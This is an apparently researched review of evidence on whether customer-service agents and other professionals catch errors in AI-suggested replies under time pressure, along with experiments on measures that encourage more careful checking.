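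If the interpretation is right, an agent who no longer thinks of a reply as her own work may feel less responsible for checking the refund date in it. But a less stressed agent may have more attention to spare for the order record. Daily mood ratings can't show which of these happens. The question is more pressing for new agents, because their mood improved most and they are the least likely to recognise a wrong answer. Without the assistant, the average agent took more than a year in the job to feel as happy as a newcomer who had it.

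### Targets, monitoring and freedom to override

Unions and governments have surveyed workers about AI more broadly, and their results are relevant to checking mainly because of what they show about agents' time and freedom. The research institute of the Federation of Korean Trade Unions surveyed 168 call-centre workers across South Korea between September and November 2025. Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, reports that 60.8% said conditions had worsened after their workplace introduced AI, and 63.1% had dealt with complaints caused by it. Respondents reported an average of 10.08 complaints a day, up from 8.55 before.

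Lee does not explain how the institute recruited the workers, and people with grievances may be keener to answer a union's questions. The respondents also had to compare the present with an earlier period from memory. Some worked at centres without AI, and the percentages fit a base of 130 people whose centres had introduced it. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the 1.5% who said management had consulted workers beforehand would be two people. The figures also cover AI in general, including automated systems that talk to customers, so they don't isolate the effects of suggested replies.

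A worker quoted in Lee's headline reports spending an extra hour on post-call processing after shifts since AI arrived. One remark can't show how common this is, but it resembles the form-filling at the power utility. In Bizhankook's *Rising Complaints, Falling Jobs*, an information-rights campaigner gives a second-hand account that KT, a Korean telecoms company, is understood to require call-centre staff to verify the output of its speech-to-text system. In Britain, the union United Tech & Allied Workers collected testimony from technology workers, including customer-support agents. Its report concluded that AI rarely removes work and more often redistributes and intensifies it, according to a forum summary, PyTorchKR's *AI Workers' Inquiry 2026* (2026).

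Some of the extra work comes from customers' own software. In The Korea Times' *When AI fails* (2026), a phone agent at a Korean bank said that automated assistants had begun to ring on behalf of customers, about once a week at first and two or three times a day within two weeks. When she explained that they could not verify a customer's identity, they argued, then asked her to ring the customer instead, which she did while other calls piled up. If such calls become common, agents will have less time to check anything else.

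Agents also need to feel free to reject a suggestion. In a statement to the US Senate from about 2023, Ameenah Salaam described a survey by her union, the Communications Workers of America, of its call-centre members. Most respondents said that automated feedback tools, which assess agents' work, worsened their stress. Greater use of AI tools was also associated with faster work, more monitoring and more discipline, though not for every kind of tool. By contrast, workers across all sectors described largely good experiences with digital tools in the European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025), but the Commission also warns that monitoring and management technology can increase stress.

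Monitoring could discourage overrides even if no manager forbids them. An agent who overrides a suggestion usually spends longer on the chat, and if the customer then complains, she has to defend her own words instead of the company's. A researcher interviewed by the DeGroote School of Business in Canada cites survey evidence that customers get better service when agents can use their experience and do not fear punishment. This is a correlation, and well-run call centres may give agents more freedom and also provide better service for other reasons. None of these survey results shows how many agents feel free to override a suggested reply, or how many have got into trouble for it.

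Agents may also be afraid to answer such questions honestly. CWA's *Call Center Workers File Charges Over Company Retaliation* alleges that Concentrix, a large outsourcing company, illegally fired two workers after a news article quoted them on the effects of AI monitoring. An agent who has heard of a case like that might hesitate to admit in an employer's survey, even an anonymous one, that she sends suggestions unread to meet her targets.

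## Laboratory experiments: time pressure and missed errors

Laboratory experiments can measure missed errors because the researchers can know which suggestions are wrong. Agents can't report errors they never noticed, and click logs don't show which suggestions were wrong. Researchers can also hurry some participants but not others. However, the participants and tasks differ from those in call centres. No experiment described here observed call-centre agents at work or involved phone calls.

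### A queue of customers who want jokes

Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, came closest to the pressure of a service job. Roughly 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*. Each participant served a line of simulated customers who wanted a joke. The participant saw a customer's ratings of four jokes, on a scale from −10 to 10, and chose one of eight other jokes for that customer. Some participants could also click a button to select the joke an algorithm had chosen based on the same four ratings.

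Participants worked for five rounds of five minutes and served one customer at a time. They earned more when the customer liked the joke, and more when the customer had not waited long. Under heavy load, a new customer arrived every 8 seconds on average. At that rate, someone who spent 12 seconds on each customer would serve about 25 of the 37 or 38 who arrived in a round and earn nothing for the dozen left in line. As in a chat queue, time spent thinking about one customer left less time for the next.

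People used the algorithm more when the load was heavy and when the algorithm was good. Compared with people who had no algorithm, those with the better one chose better jokes and those with the worse one chose slightly worse jokes. Participants with an algorithm got through customers faster than those without only when the load was heavy and the algorithm was good, although *Algorithm Reliance* notes that everyone would have gained from working faster. People in that busy group sped up in the later rounds as they increasingly took the algorithm's choice by default.

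*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a range of behaviour from deliberate consultation to automatic defaulting. The participants who defaulted in this experiment had some reason to. The algorithm worked from the same information they had, and the good version probably made better use of it. They also could not look up the right joke, as an agent can look up an order record. The experiment therefore shows that load makes people defer to software, but not that it makes them miss errors they could have caught.

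At Alibaba, each extra open chat slightly lowered an agent's use of suggestions, the opposite of the result in the joke task. This could be because participants in the joke task accepted the algorithm's choice by clicking a button, with no draft to read first, and had no stock answer in memory that would have been quicker. They also saw straight away what they had earned from each customer, so they could learn how good the algorithm was by using it, whereas an agent who sends a wrong refund date usually hears nothing about it.

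### Puzzles against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues used a task with checkable answers. Online volunteers played doctors prescribing medicines to sick aliens. Each alien came with symptoms and its own rules for which symptoms called for which medicine. Participants could always find the best of the five medicines by working through the rules, without outside information.

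A system recommended a medicine and gave a one-line explanation. It chose the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The best medicine scored 1 point and the second-best half a point, so anyone who always followed the system would have averaged 0.70 points. Swaroop and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that a participant accepted.

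In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. In half the conditions, the screen had no clock. In the other half, one timer counted down the whole session and another showed a recommended 60 seconds for each alien, turning orange and then red as the time ran out. Nothing happened if a participant overran.

| Help from the system | Seconds per alien, without and with timers | Average score | Poor recommendations accepted |
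|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |
| Recommendation shown at the start | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
| Recommendation shown after the person's own answer | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |

The middle row most resembles a suggested reply. With the timers running, people accepted many more poor recommendations, and the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. When people had to give their own answer first, the increase was smaller and only marginal.

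Hurried people had good reason to rely on the system. Time pressure lowered their scores by 15 points out of 100 without it, but by only 3 with it. They also finished nearly twice as many aliens. A firm might consider that well worthwhile, unless the poor recommendations people failed to catch were the expensive ones.

The figures for over-reliance include some people who did check the recommendation. A second-best medicine was a correct answer, and a participant could easily confirm that the rules allowed it, then move on without looking for a better one. Similarly, an agent handling Maria's refund can confirm that card refunds take ten working days and correct the draft, without scrolling up to find that she asked for a replacement pair.

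Participants differed a good deal in how often they accepted poor recommendations, and those who accepted more in the first ten minutes tended to accept more in the last ten. The half who relied less on the system scored higher than both the system alone and people working without it, even under time pressure. The more reliant half did not score higher than the system alone when under time pressure.

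Conditions for checking were better than in a call centre in some ways and worse in others. The recommended minute is about four times the average gap between message and reply at Alibaba, and the screen showed everything needed for a check. But participants had done only a few practice puzzles, and accuracy had little effect on their pay, which was $7 plus a $3 bonus for the best performer in each condition. Two in five recommendations were also suboptimal, so participants had far more practice at finding faults than an agent whose software is right 95% of the time.

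An older experiment by Cao and colleagues got a different result. As Swaroop and colleagues summarise it, participants always gave their own answer before they saw the system's. Having less time to study the problem at the start did not consistently make them rely on the system more, and having less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less.

Hurried people may take whichever answer needs the least further work, which would help explain these differing results. Accepting a recommendation that is there at the start is quicker than working through the rules, but once people have their own answer, keeping it is quicker than weighing up a new one.

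| Setting | Quickest course for someone in a hurry | Effect of pressure on reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Joke queue | Click for the algorithm's choice | Up |
| Alien puzzles, recommendation at the start | Accept the recommendation | Up |
| Cao and colleagues, less time to reconsider | Keep one's own answer | Usually down |
| Alibaba's text chats, more chats open | For a routine question, send a stock answer | Slightly down |

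This fits the prediction that busy agents will accept more suggestions when they appear as a draft in the reply box than when they appear in a side panel, but none of these experiments compared the two layouts under load.

### The pull of a suggested number

Experts also rely on suggestions more when they are hurried, although it is less clear that they make more mistakes. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, judged them again with a prediction from a detection system. Half the images in each session had a time limit. The predictions came from a working system, which detected cells very accurately on about half the images and made substantial errors of its own on the rest.

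The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In about 7% of the assisted judgements, an expert who had been right without help switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction. Time pressure didn't make these switches more frequent, but the final estimates were further from the truth when they happened under pressure.

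The finding on frequency is weak evidence that pressure has no effect. With 28 experts and 20 images there were 560 assisted judgements, so 7% is about 40 cases. If these were evenly split, about 20 occurred with a time limit and 20 without, and a moderate effect could easily go undetected in numbers that small. Some of the 40 switches may also have been unrelated to the system, because a person who estimates a borderline image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes give answers on different sides of the cutoff.

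The 7% is a share of all judgements, including those on images the system got right, so it also isn't the share of wrong predictions that experts accepted. If the system had been wrong on a quarter of the images, 7% of all judgements would be 28% of the judgements made with a wrong prediction.

The evidence that pressure increased the system's influence is better, because it uses all the estimates. Researchers measure this kind of influence with the weight of advice:

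weight of advice = (final answer − own answer) ÷ (advice − own answer)

Suppose an agent plans to offer Maria a £20 credit, sees £10 in the draft, and settles on £15. The weight is (15 − 20) ÷ (10 − 20), or 0.5. It ranges from 0, if the agent ignores the draft, to 1, if the agent adopts its figure. In earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and family doctors who assessed cancer risk with a system's help moved about 54%.

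Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model built on the same idea. The system's prediction influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own earlier judgement did, and its influence was greater under time pressure. Psychologists use the term anchoring for the way a number people have already seen pulls their estimates towards it. It affects people who edit a suggestion as well as those who accept it, so an agent who changes £10 to £15 may still have been influenced by the £10. Experts who had more experience, or were more confident when working alone, relied on the system less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so confidence is not a good sign that someone has checked the suggestion.

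Other experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues cite some in which people relied more on automation when short of time, and one in which they relied on it less. A time limit strengthened anchoring when people predicted students' performance with a system's help, but made no significant difference to it when consumers judged prices.

Wenker's *Who Wrote this?* (2023) combined an online experiment with interviews to study smart replies, like Google's, in workplace messages. He argues that time pressure, complacency and priming shift some of the choice over what to say from the user to the software. Priming means that a suggestion changes what people go on to write even if they don't use it. His results support an influence on both the content of messages and people's behaviour, though he also found that suggestions can strengthen the user's control. The study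 concerns who shapes a message rather than whether the message is correct, and an agent could be strongly influenced by a correct suggestion. But it suggests that an agent who overrides a draft may still carry part of it into the reply, perhaps including a mistaken assumption about what the customer wants.

### Doctors and faulty drafts

Doctors who answer patients' written messages do a job much closer to an agent's. A patient asks a question, software drafts a reply, and the doctor is supposed to compare the draft with the patient's record before sending it. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*, gave 20 practising primary-care doctors a simulated inbox in which four of the drafts contained errors. Between 35 and 45% of the doctors sent each erroneous draft unchanged. Only one doctor dealt with all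 four errors.

The share of faulty drafts sent unedited is a minimum for the share of errors that reach the recipient, because an edited draft can still contain the error. It is also imprecise in a small sample. If 8 of 20 doctors send a faulty draft unedited, the true rate among similar doctors could plausibly be between about 20% and 60%.

The figure of one doctor in 20 is less bad than it sounds, because even someone who stops 60% of faulty drafts will stop four in a row only about one time in eight, if the chance of stopping each draft is independent of the others. But an agent who sends a hundred replies a day will see far more than four errors over a few months, so even a good checker will let many through.

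The experiment shows that doctors' training and responsibility for patients aren't enough to make their checking reliable. It didn't compare hurried doctors with unhurried ones, so it can't show how much time pressure contributed to the missed errors.

In some ways, doctors should be better than agents at catching errors. They know enough medicine to recognise some false statements without opening the record, whereas an agent can't tell from general knowledge whether the company refunded Maria on 3 March. Doctors also have more reason to check carefully, because a wrong reply can injure a patient and they may be held responsible. And they don't usually have three patients expecting answers within seconds.

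Agents have some advantages over doctors because they deal with a narrow range of problems many times a day and can often answer a question from the order record alone, while a doctor may need to weigh symptoms, drugs and test results. The doctors in the experiment may also have checked less carefully than they would have at work, since a simulated patient can't be harmed. New agents lack both a doctor's training and an experienced agent's familiarity with the job, so they are probably the worst checkers.

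Clinicians in real practices treat drafts more cautiously than one might expect from the simulation. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the activity logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of drafts. Better instructions to the model raised use from 12% to 20%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts and reports that use was low in live pilots and that clinicians edited nearly all the drafts before sending them. Alibaba's agents used suggestions in a similar share of chats but edited them in only about a fifth of those chats.

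Clinicians may have made many of the edits to shorten the drafts, since the drafts in the pilots tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies. A clinician who uses one draft in five because the rest are too wordy could still send every short draft that contains an error.

### What the suggestion leaves out

Agents usually check a draft by going through what it contains. In Maria's case, an agent can confirm that the amount, date and card match the payment record, then send a reply that doesn't mention the postage she also asked about. To catch an omission, the agent has to work out what a complete reply would contain, which is most of the work the draft was supposed to save.

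Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, separated the two kinds of failure. They asked 18 clinicians from nine American medical institutions to spend about eight hours each labelling medical notes. The clinicians had to find every phrase that referred to a medical concept and match it to one of more than 400,000 standard labels. The abbreviation "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student.

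The software helped in two ways. In one, the clinician selected a phrase and the system offered ten possible labels, much as Uber's system offered agents three reply templates. In the other, the system had already marked phrases and filled in labels, which the clinician could change, delete or accept with a click. Levy and colleagues varied how much help the system gave and how accurate it was.

With the list of ten, clinicians were good at noticing when none of the labels fitted, and searched for a better one. But when they expected the right label to be on the list and it wasn't, they tended to settle for a poor one from the list. Agents face the same risk when a customer's problem fits none of a classifier's categories.

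With the labels already filled in, clinicians changed many of the wrong ones but were a little more reluctant to remove labels from phrases that should have had none. They also added fewer labels of their own, so concepts the system had missed were more likely to stay unlabelled. In a survey afterwards, the clinicians thought they had been thorough and didn't mention any change in how they worked. Their earlier skill at the task didn't predict who would trust the system too much or add fewer labels.

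According to the summary by Swaroop and colleagues, clinicians spent longer on items with incorrect recommendations but were still less accurate on them than on items with correct ones. Hesitation is therefore a sign that someone has noticed a problem, but it doesn't guarantee that they will solve it. The experiment had no time-limited condition, so it can't show whether hurried people would stop looking for omissions first. That seems likely, because nothing on the screen prompts them to look.

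A company that tests its agents only on drafts containing false statements could badly overestimate how well they check. An agent might correct every wrong date but still often send incomplete answers. In the log, those answers would look like sound suggestions that the agent was right to accept. A fair test would also include drafts that are accurate but omit something important.

### Worse judgement or readier acceptance?

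Hurried people may accept more wrong suggestions because they are less able to tell them from right ones (a lower *d′*) or because they are more willing to accept any suggestion (a higher *c*). Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how many right suggestions people accepted as well as how many wrong ones, but Swaroop and colleagues reported results only for poor recommendations.

Suppose that people without timers accepted 80% of the best recommendations. The share they accepted with timers would then depend on what the pressure did to them:

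| Condition | Best recommendations accepted | Poor ones accepted | *d′* | *r* − *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No timers | 80% (assumed) | 41% | 1.07 | 0.39 |
| Timers, people only readier to accept | 90% | 59% | 1.07 | 0.31 |
| Timers, people only less able to tell | 65% | 59% | 0.16 | 0.06 |

With timers, people accepted 18 more of every 100 poor recommendations, which could account for the whole drop in average score from 0.77 to 0.74. Poor recommendations made up 40% of the total. If people accepted second-best and wrong ones equally often, an accepted poor recommendation earned 0.25 points on average. If someone who rejected it would have earned about 0.7, the extra acceptances would lower the average score by 0.40 × 0.18 × 0.45, or about 0.03.

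Scores on the other puzzles therefore cannot have fallen much, although people working without the system did much worse when hurried. If acceptance of the best recommendations had fallen from 80% to 65%, the average score would have dropped by at least another 0.04. This estimate is rough, but it fits better with people accepting recommendations more readily than with their becoming much worse at judging them. The joke queue results also support this explanation, since people under heavy load took more of the algorithm's advice and those with the good algorithm chose better jokes than people without one. So does the pathology experiment, in which the system's help reduced the loss of accuracy under time pressure.

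The discrimination score *r* − *w* falls in both timed rows. It drops from 0.39 to 0.31 even for people who see the faults as clearly as before, because they were already accepting most of the good recommendations and had more room to accept bad ones. A company that watched only this score could wrongly conclude that its agents needed training, when they needed a reason, or the time, to act on their doubts.

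Time pressure may harm agents' judgement more than it harmed these participants'. The rules for each alien were next to the recommendation, and the pathologists had the tissue in front of them, so even a quick look gave participants some evidence. An agent checking a draft refund date has almost no evidence of whether it is right without opening the payment record.

The effort of checking also affected whether suggestions helped in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), in which people saw a system's two most likely answers to each question. The researchers read through individual items on which this had helped or harmed. Suggestions tended to fail when checking them took more effort than answering unaided, or when they introduced a distracting wrong answer. They tended to help when they drew attention to the relevant part of the material, where people could check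 for themselves. The study did not test the effect of a time limit, but this reading of the items suggests that a draft shown beside the right line of the order record would be more useful in a busy hour than one shown alone.

### From the laboratory to the chat queue

No participant in these experiments handled several conversations at once. Even in the joke queue, which came closest, people finished with one customer before turning to the next. The experiments therefore did not test complacency caused by competing tasks, one of the main reasons an agent with three open chats might miss an error.

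The experiments also used many more wrong suggestions than a working system should produce. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so an agent whose software is wrong 2% of the time may catch a smaller share than these participants did, although there would be far fewer errors to catch.

Time pressure may also affect how people work after it ends. In an experiment before their main one, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Over-reliance on recommendations shown at the start rose only from 51% without timers to 56% with them, which could be chance. People who had worked with timers kept up the faster pace after the timers disappeared, so the two kinds of block became hard to tell apart. The larger effect appeared only when separate groups worked with and without timers.

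Alibaba's comparison of each agent's busier and quieter chats has the same weakness. An agent who learned to decide in seven seconds during a rush may, out of habit, decide just as quickly on a slow morning instead of using the extra time to open the payment record. The comparison would then show little effect of workload, even if years of busy shifts had changed how that agent checks every reply.

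## Experiments on getting people to check more carefully

Giving agents fewer chats would leave them more time to check suggested replies, but the company would need more agents. Researchers have tested cheaper measures, such as holding people accountable for errors, making suggestions take more effort to accept, showing the evidence beside them, and adding a second checker. Most participants were students or online volunteers with no customer waiting. Only the trial of Caddy, a British AI assistant for advice workers, took place in a working service, and it covered phone calls.

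All of these measures cost money. The costs below use the same invented figures as the worked example on when checking pays: an agent's time costs £15 an hour, or about 0.4p a second, and an error that reaches the customer costs the firm £10.

### Making people answer for errors

Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 participants, 160 of whom worked in retail and had experience responding to customers. Participants played an employee in a written scenario and reviewed something an AI system had produced. Le and Kunz told some of them to verify everything thoroughly, submit it to a manager and justify their decisions. They told the others that basic verification was enough and that no manager would review the work. The two groups therefore differed both in how carefully they were told to check and in whether they would have to justify their decisions.

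Three of the experiments have results on what people decided. In one, participants accepted or rejected four social-media posts for a clothes shop, two of which contradicted the facts they had been given, for example by saying that the shop never closed. People who felt less accountable rated themselves as more complacent, and people who rated themselves as more complacent accepted more of the faulty posts. Complacency made no clear difference to how often people accepted the accurate posts, so there was no sign that feeling accountable made them reject accurate posts. In the other two experiments, retail workers and a third group each reviewed one faulty text. Again, people who felt less accountable rated themselves as more complacent, and those who did so were more likely to accept the faulty text.

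This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the analysis appears to use how accountable people said they felt, not which instructions they were randomly given. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. Adding the link through complacency to the direct link gives a rough overall effect. For each point less accountable people felt, their odds of accepting an error ranged from 13% lower to about 20% higher, depending on the error. Accountability may well help, but these results don't show how many more errors people would catch.

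The other experiments relied on people's ratings of their own attitudes. In Study 3, participants played a customer-service worker handling a refund. The customer had said that a charger was missing, and the system's report left this out. Besides accountability, Le and Kunz varied the refund procedure (five steps described briefly or in detail) and the workload (a few requests or several urgent tasks). The table shows how much self-rated complacency rose for each one-point drop in how accountable people felt.

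| Procedure | Workload | Rise in complacency | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Light | 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.30 |
| Brief | Heavy | 0.00 | −0.22 to 0.23 |
| Detailed | Light | 0.12 | −0.10 to 0.33 |
| Detailed | Heavy | 0.37 | 0.15 to 0.59 |

Accountability seems to matter most when people have both a complicated procedure to follow and a lot to do, as many agents do. But the intervals overlap, and the participants had only read that they were busy. A heavy workload by itself had no clear effect on complacency. The practical effect of accountability was also small. The instructions changed felt accountability by about 0.9 points, which would change willingness to check the system's output by roughly 0.16 points in the busiest condition, on a scale where people typically differed by about one point.

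In Study 5, participants handled a warranty claim for a television. A diagnostic report suggested a fault inside the set, but the system's letter attributed the problem to the customer's electricity supply. Le and Kunz told some participants that the company would judge them on whether they followed its review procedure, and others that it would judge them on results, including customer satisfaction. Each extra point of complacency was associated with a 0.43-point rise in self-rated tendency to accept a wrong output among participants judged on procedure, but there was no clear link among those judged on results (−0.09, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.21).

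This suggests that a company should assess whether the refund was right, not just whether the agent opened the order record. But on average, people who were held accountable for results were no less likely to go along with errors.

Le and Kunz did not report how long people took. Telling agents they are accountable takes no time per reply, but it will help them catch errors only if they then spend longer checking, and those extra seconds would count against them under a handle-time target.

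### Making acceptance take more effort

Better evidence comes from a classroom experiment by Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*. Students on an American data-science course drafted a short research proposal, and a language model suggested eight revisions to each draft. Four were sound, and four had deliberate flaws: an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant source of data, an illogical reading of the possible results, and a structure that didn't suit a proposal. Tao and colleagues randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and 64 to also write a brief reason for each decision.

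| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Discrimination (*r* − *w*) | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Time per suggestion, students who accepted all eight | 7 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Time per suggestion, other students | 15 seconds | 37 seconds |

Each time is the group's median total for the eight suggestions, divided by eight. Students who had to give reasons stopped many more flawed suggestions without rejecting more sound ones. Calculated from the percentages, *d′*, which measures how well people tell sound suggestions from flawed ones, rose from about 0.5 to 1.3. If the request for reasons had only made students warier, they would have rejected more sound suggestions too.

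Extra clicks alone did not help. In a third group, students could accept all eight suggestions with one choice, and 32% did so. Among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately but gave no reasons, 31% accepted all eight. Adding a confirmation button to a company's reply panel would therefore probably help little.

Even when they gave written reasons, students accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions. Many of their reasons were only a few words long, such as "worth adding", and some students pasted the same phrase repeatedly. Only 14 of those who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it might be false, while more objected that it didn't fit their argument. An agent could likewise reject a draft to Maria because it sounds too casual, without noticing that nobody has issued her refund.

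Writing reasons added about 22 seconds per suggestion for students who didn't accept everything. That much of an agent's time would cost 9p. If written reasons stopped the same extra 24 of every 100 wrong suggestions in customer service, they would save the firm 12p per reply when 5% of suggestions are wrong. They would cover their cost whenever more than about 3.8% are wrong. At a 1% error rate, they would be worthwhile only if an average error cost more than £38.

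The benefit in a call centre would probably be smaller. Half of the suggestions shown to the students were flawed, so they had good reason to stay alert. An agent who has to type reasons when 95 of every 100 suggestions are sound may soon start typing "fine" instead of a real reason. Tao and colleagues recommend telling people what to evaluate and what evidence to look for. For example, a company could ask agents to select the line in the payment record that supports a refund date. That would be harder to do without looking at the record, but the experiment did not test anything like this.

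Questions that prompt reflection have given less encouraging results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews, in which a system first produced a plan and then a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained an error, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final assessment, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered neither.

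People missed the fewest errors after the question about assumptions and the most after the what-if question, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But after correction for multiple comparisons, no group differed reliably from the people who had answered no questions, either in missed errors or in wrongly rejecting sound drafts. Asking both kinds of question had no clear advantage over asking one, although people who got both rated them as more helpful, so these ratings are a poor guide to whether a prompt helps people catch errors.

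Some doubt remains because a further analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants, shows significantly lower accuracy in the assumptions group than in the group without questions. That analysis also reverses the difference between tasks with and without errors, so the outcome may have been coded backwards. If so, it shows higher accuracy with the assumptions question.

In Maria's case, a question about assumptions might lead an agent to notice that the draft assumes her parcel reached the warehouse. A what-if question about the refund is less likely to prompt the agent to check the order record. If reading and answering a question takes 15 seconds, it costs about 6p, which is hard to justify for every reply when the benefit is so uncertain.

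### Showing the evidence next to the suggestion

Checking takes less effort when the evidence is easy to find. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied help with finding evidence in court files. When someone sued for a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment. Court staff in Los Angeles then have about four minutes per case to confirm that the file, about 55 pages on average, meets more than a dozen requirements.

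The researchers built an assistant that gives a recommendation on each requirement and cites the passages or tables it used, highlighting them in the original documents. In a test with 66 law students, those who had the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement than those without it. The gains were largest for requirements that required a long search through the documents, where errors fell by up to 62% and time by up to 34%.

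A gain in both speed and accuracy is unusual, but the experiment compared an assistant that cites evidence with no assistant at all, so some or all of the gain could have come from the recommendations rather than the citations. Isolating the effect of the citations would require a third group that received the same recommendations without citations. The overall accuracy figure also doesn't separate how often students accepted wrong recommendations from how often they rejected right ones. The students had more time than court staff, too.

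Worledge and colleagues describe two earlier findings that support the use of citations. In an experiment with 206 law students, highlighting the relevant parts of legal complaints cut the time taken by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Other research has found that explanations reduce over-reliance when people can use them to check an answer against evidence, but that free-form text explanations can increase it. A sentence explaining the system's claim that Maria's refund is on its way could therefore make an agent less careful, whereas showing the payment record would let the agent check the claim.

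Opening a citation costs 4p if it takes 10 seconds, and it can save the agent a longer search. Companies therefore have little reason to restrict citations to important replies. However, agents can't tell from a citation what a draft leaves out, and they can't confirm the facts of a customer's account from a link to a policy.

### Withholding some suggestions

A system can also show no suggestion when its confidence is below a threshold, as classifiers do. This removes some errors and may also change how people treat the suggestions they still see.

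In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal-finance decisions with advice from an AI system. The system always advised some participants but sometimes withheld advice from others, who were told that it would advise selectively. In fact, the researchers chose at random which advice to withhold, and all the advice was sound, so any difference between the groups came from how people reacted to the selective system, not from better advice.

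When the system gave advice selectively, people who rated their own expertise highly accepted more of it, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgement. Their willingness to take advice also fell less as the decisions went on. People who rated their expertise as low tended to accept less of the advice when it was selective.

The experiment included no wrong advice, so it could measure changes in under-reliance but not in how many errors people caught. In a call centre, if a system withheld some suggestions, confident agents might accept more of the right ones it still showed, but also more of the wrong ones. New agents, who seem to gain most from suggestions, might start to ignore good ones. Real systems would also withhold suggestions on difficult questions rather than at random, so new agents would lose help when they most need it.

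When no suggestion appears, the agent has nothing to check but has to write the reply. At the threshold of 0.9 in Laskar and colleagues' test, about 37% of requests would get no suggestion. If each of those replies took an agent 20 seconds longer, the average time across all replies would rise by about 7 seconds, at a cost of about 3p per reply. A company could limit this cost by setting a high threshold only for subjects such as product safety, where it would rather have agents follow the written procedure than edit a doubtful draft.

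### A supervisor who approves every answer

Caddy assigns the second check to a supervisor. Citizens Advice, a British charity network that helps people with debt, benefits, housing and other problems, developed the software in Greater Manchester and later worked on it with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government unit. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes how it works. An adviser types a question about a client's case, and Caddy searches Citizens Advice's own guidance and GOV.UK, the government's website, then drafts an answer with links. The supervisor can edit the draft and must approve or reject it. The adviser then explains the approved answer to the client.

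Advisers using Caddy don't see unapproved drafts, so they cannot send one by mistake. If a supervisor rejects an answer, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments, according to *Introducing Caddy*, i.AI's technical guide.

Six local offices took part in a randomised trial of Caddy, an AI assistant for advisers. i.AI's project page, *Caddy*, reports that 80% of answers were good enough to pass to advisers without revision, and that the software and supervisor together took about four minutes to return an answer. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that the results came from more than 1,000 calls. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as a control group to say they felt confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

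Accounts of the time saved differ, partly because they measure different things. Stanford Law School reports that response time fell from ten minutes to four, which it calls a 50% drop but is actually 60%. Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025), which carries a Sky News report, says the average phone call fell from eight minutes to four. Both report shorter times with the assistant, but neither measures the supervisor's check separately. Advisers used to put difficult questions to a supervisor by chat, so part of the saving probably came from supervisors no longer having to research and type the answers.

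The approval rate also doesn't measure accuracy, although Stanford Law School treats it as if it did, because supervisors may approve wrong answers and revise right ones. Suppose that 20 of every 100 drafts contain an error. If supervisors stop 12 of them and also revise 8 sound drafts, they approve 80%, as in the trial, but 8 of those 80 approved answers (10%) are still wrong. To measure accuracy, i.AI would need to have experts review the approved answers again, or give supervisors some drafts with planted errors.

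Adding a second checker may also make the first less careful. In Study 4 of Le and Kunz's series, participants scheduled appointments at a clinic. Complacent people were less willing to check the system's work if they had read that they were part of a closely connected team, but not if they had read that they worked independently. Similarly, an adviser who receives an approved answer may assume that the supervisor has dealt with everything, even though only the adviser has heard the client describe the problem. The experiment measured willingness to check, not errors, so it only suggests that approval could have this drawback.

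A four-minute wait is bearable on an advice call, where the adviser can ask about other parts of the problem in the meantime, but it would be too long in the Alibaba chats, where the average gap between message and reply was about 15 seconds. Supervisors' limited capacity is a larger problem. A supervisor who needs one minute per answer and works seven hours a day could approve 420 answers, enough for about four agents who each send 100 replies a day. If only 5% of replies needed approval, the same supervisor could cover 84 agents.

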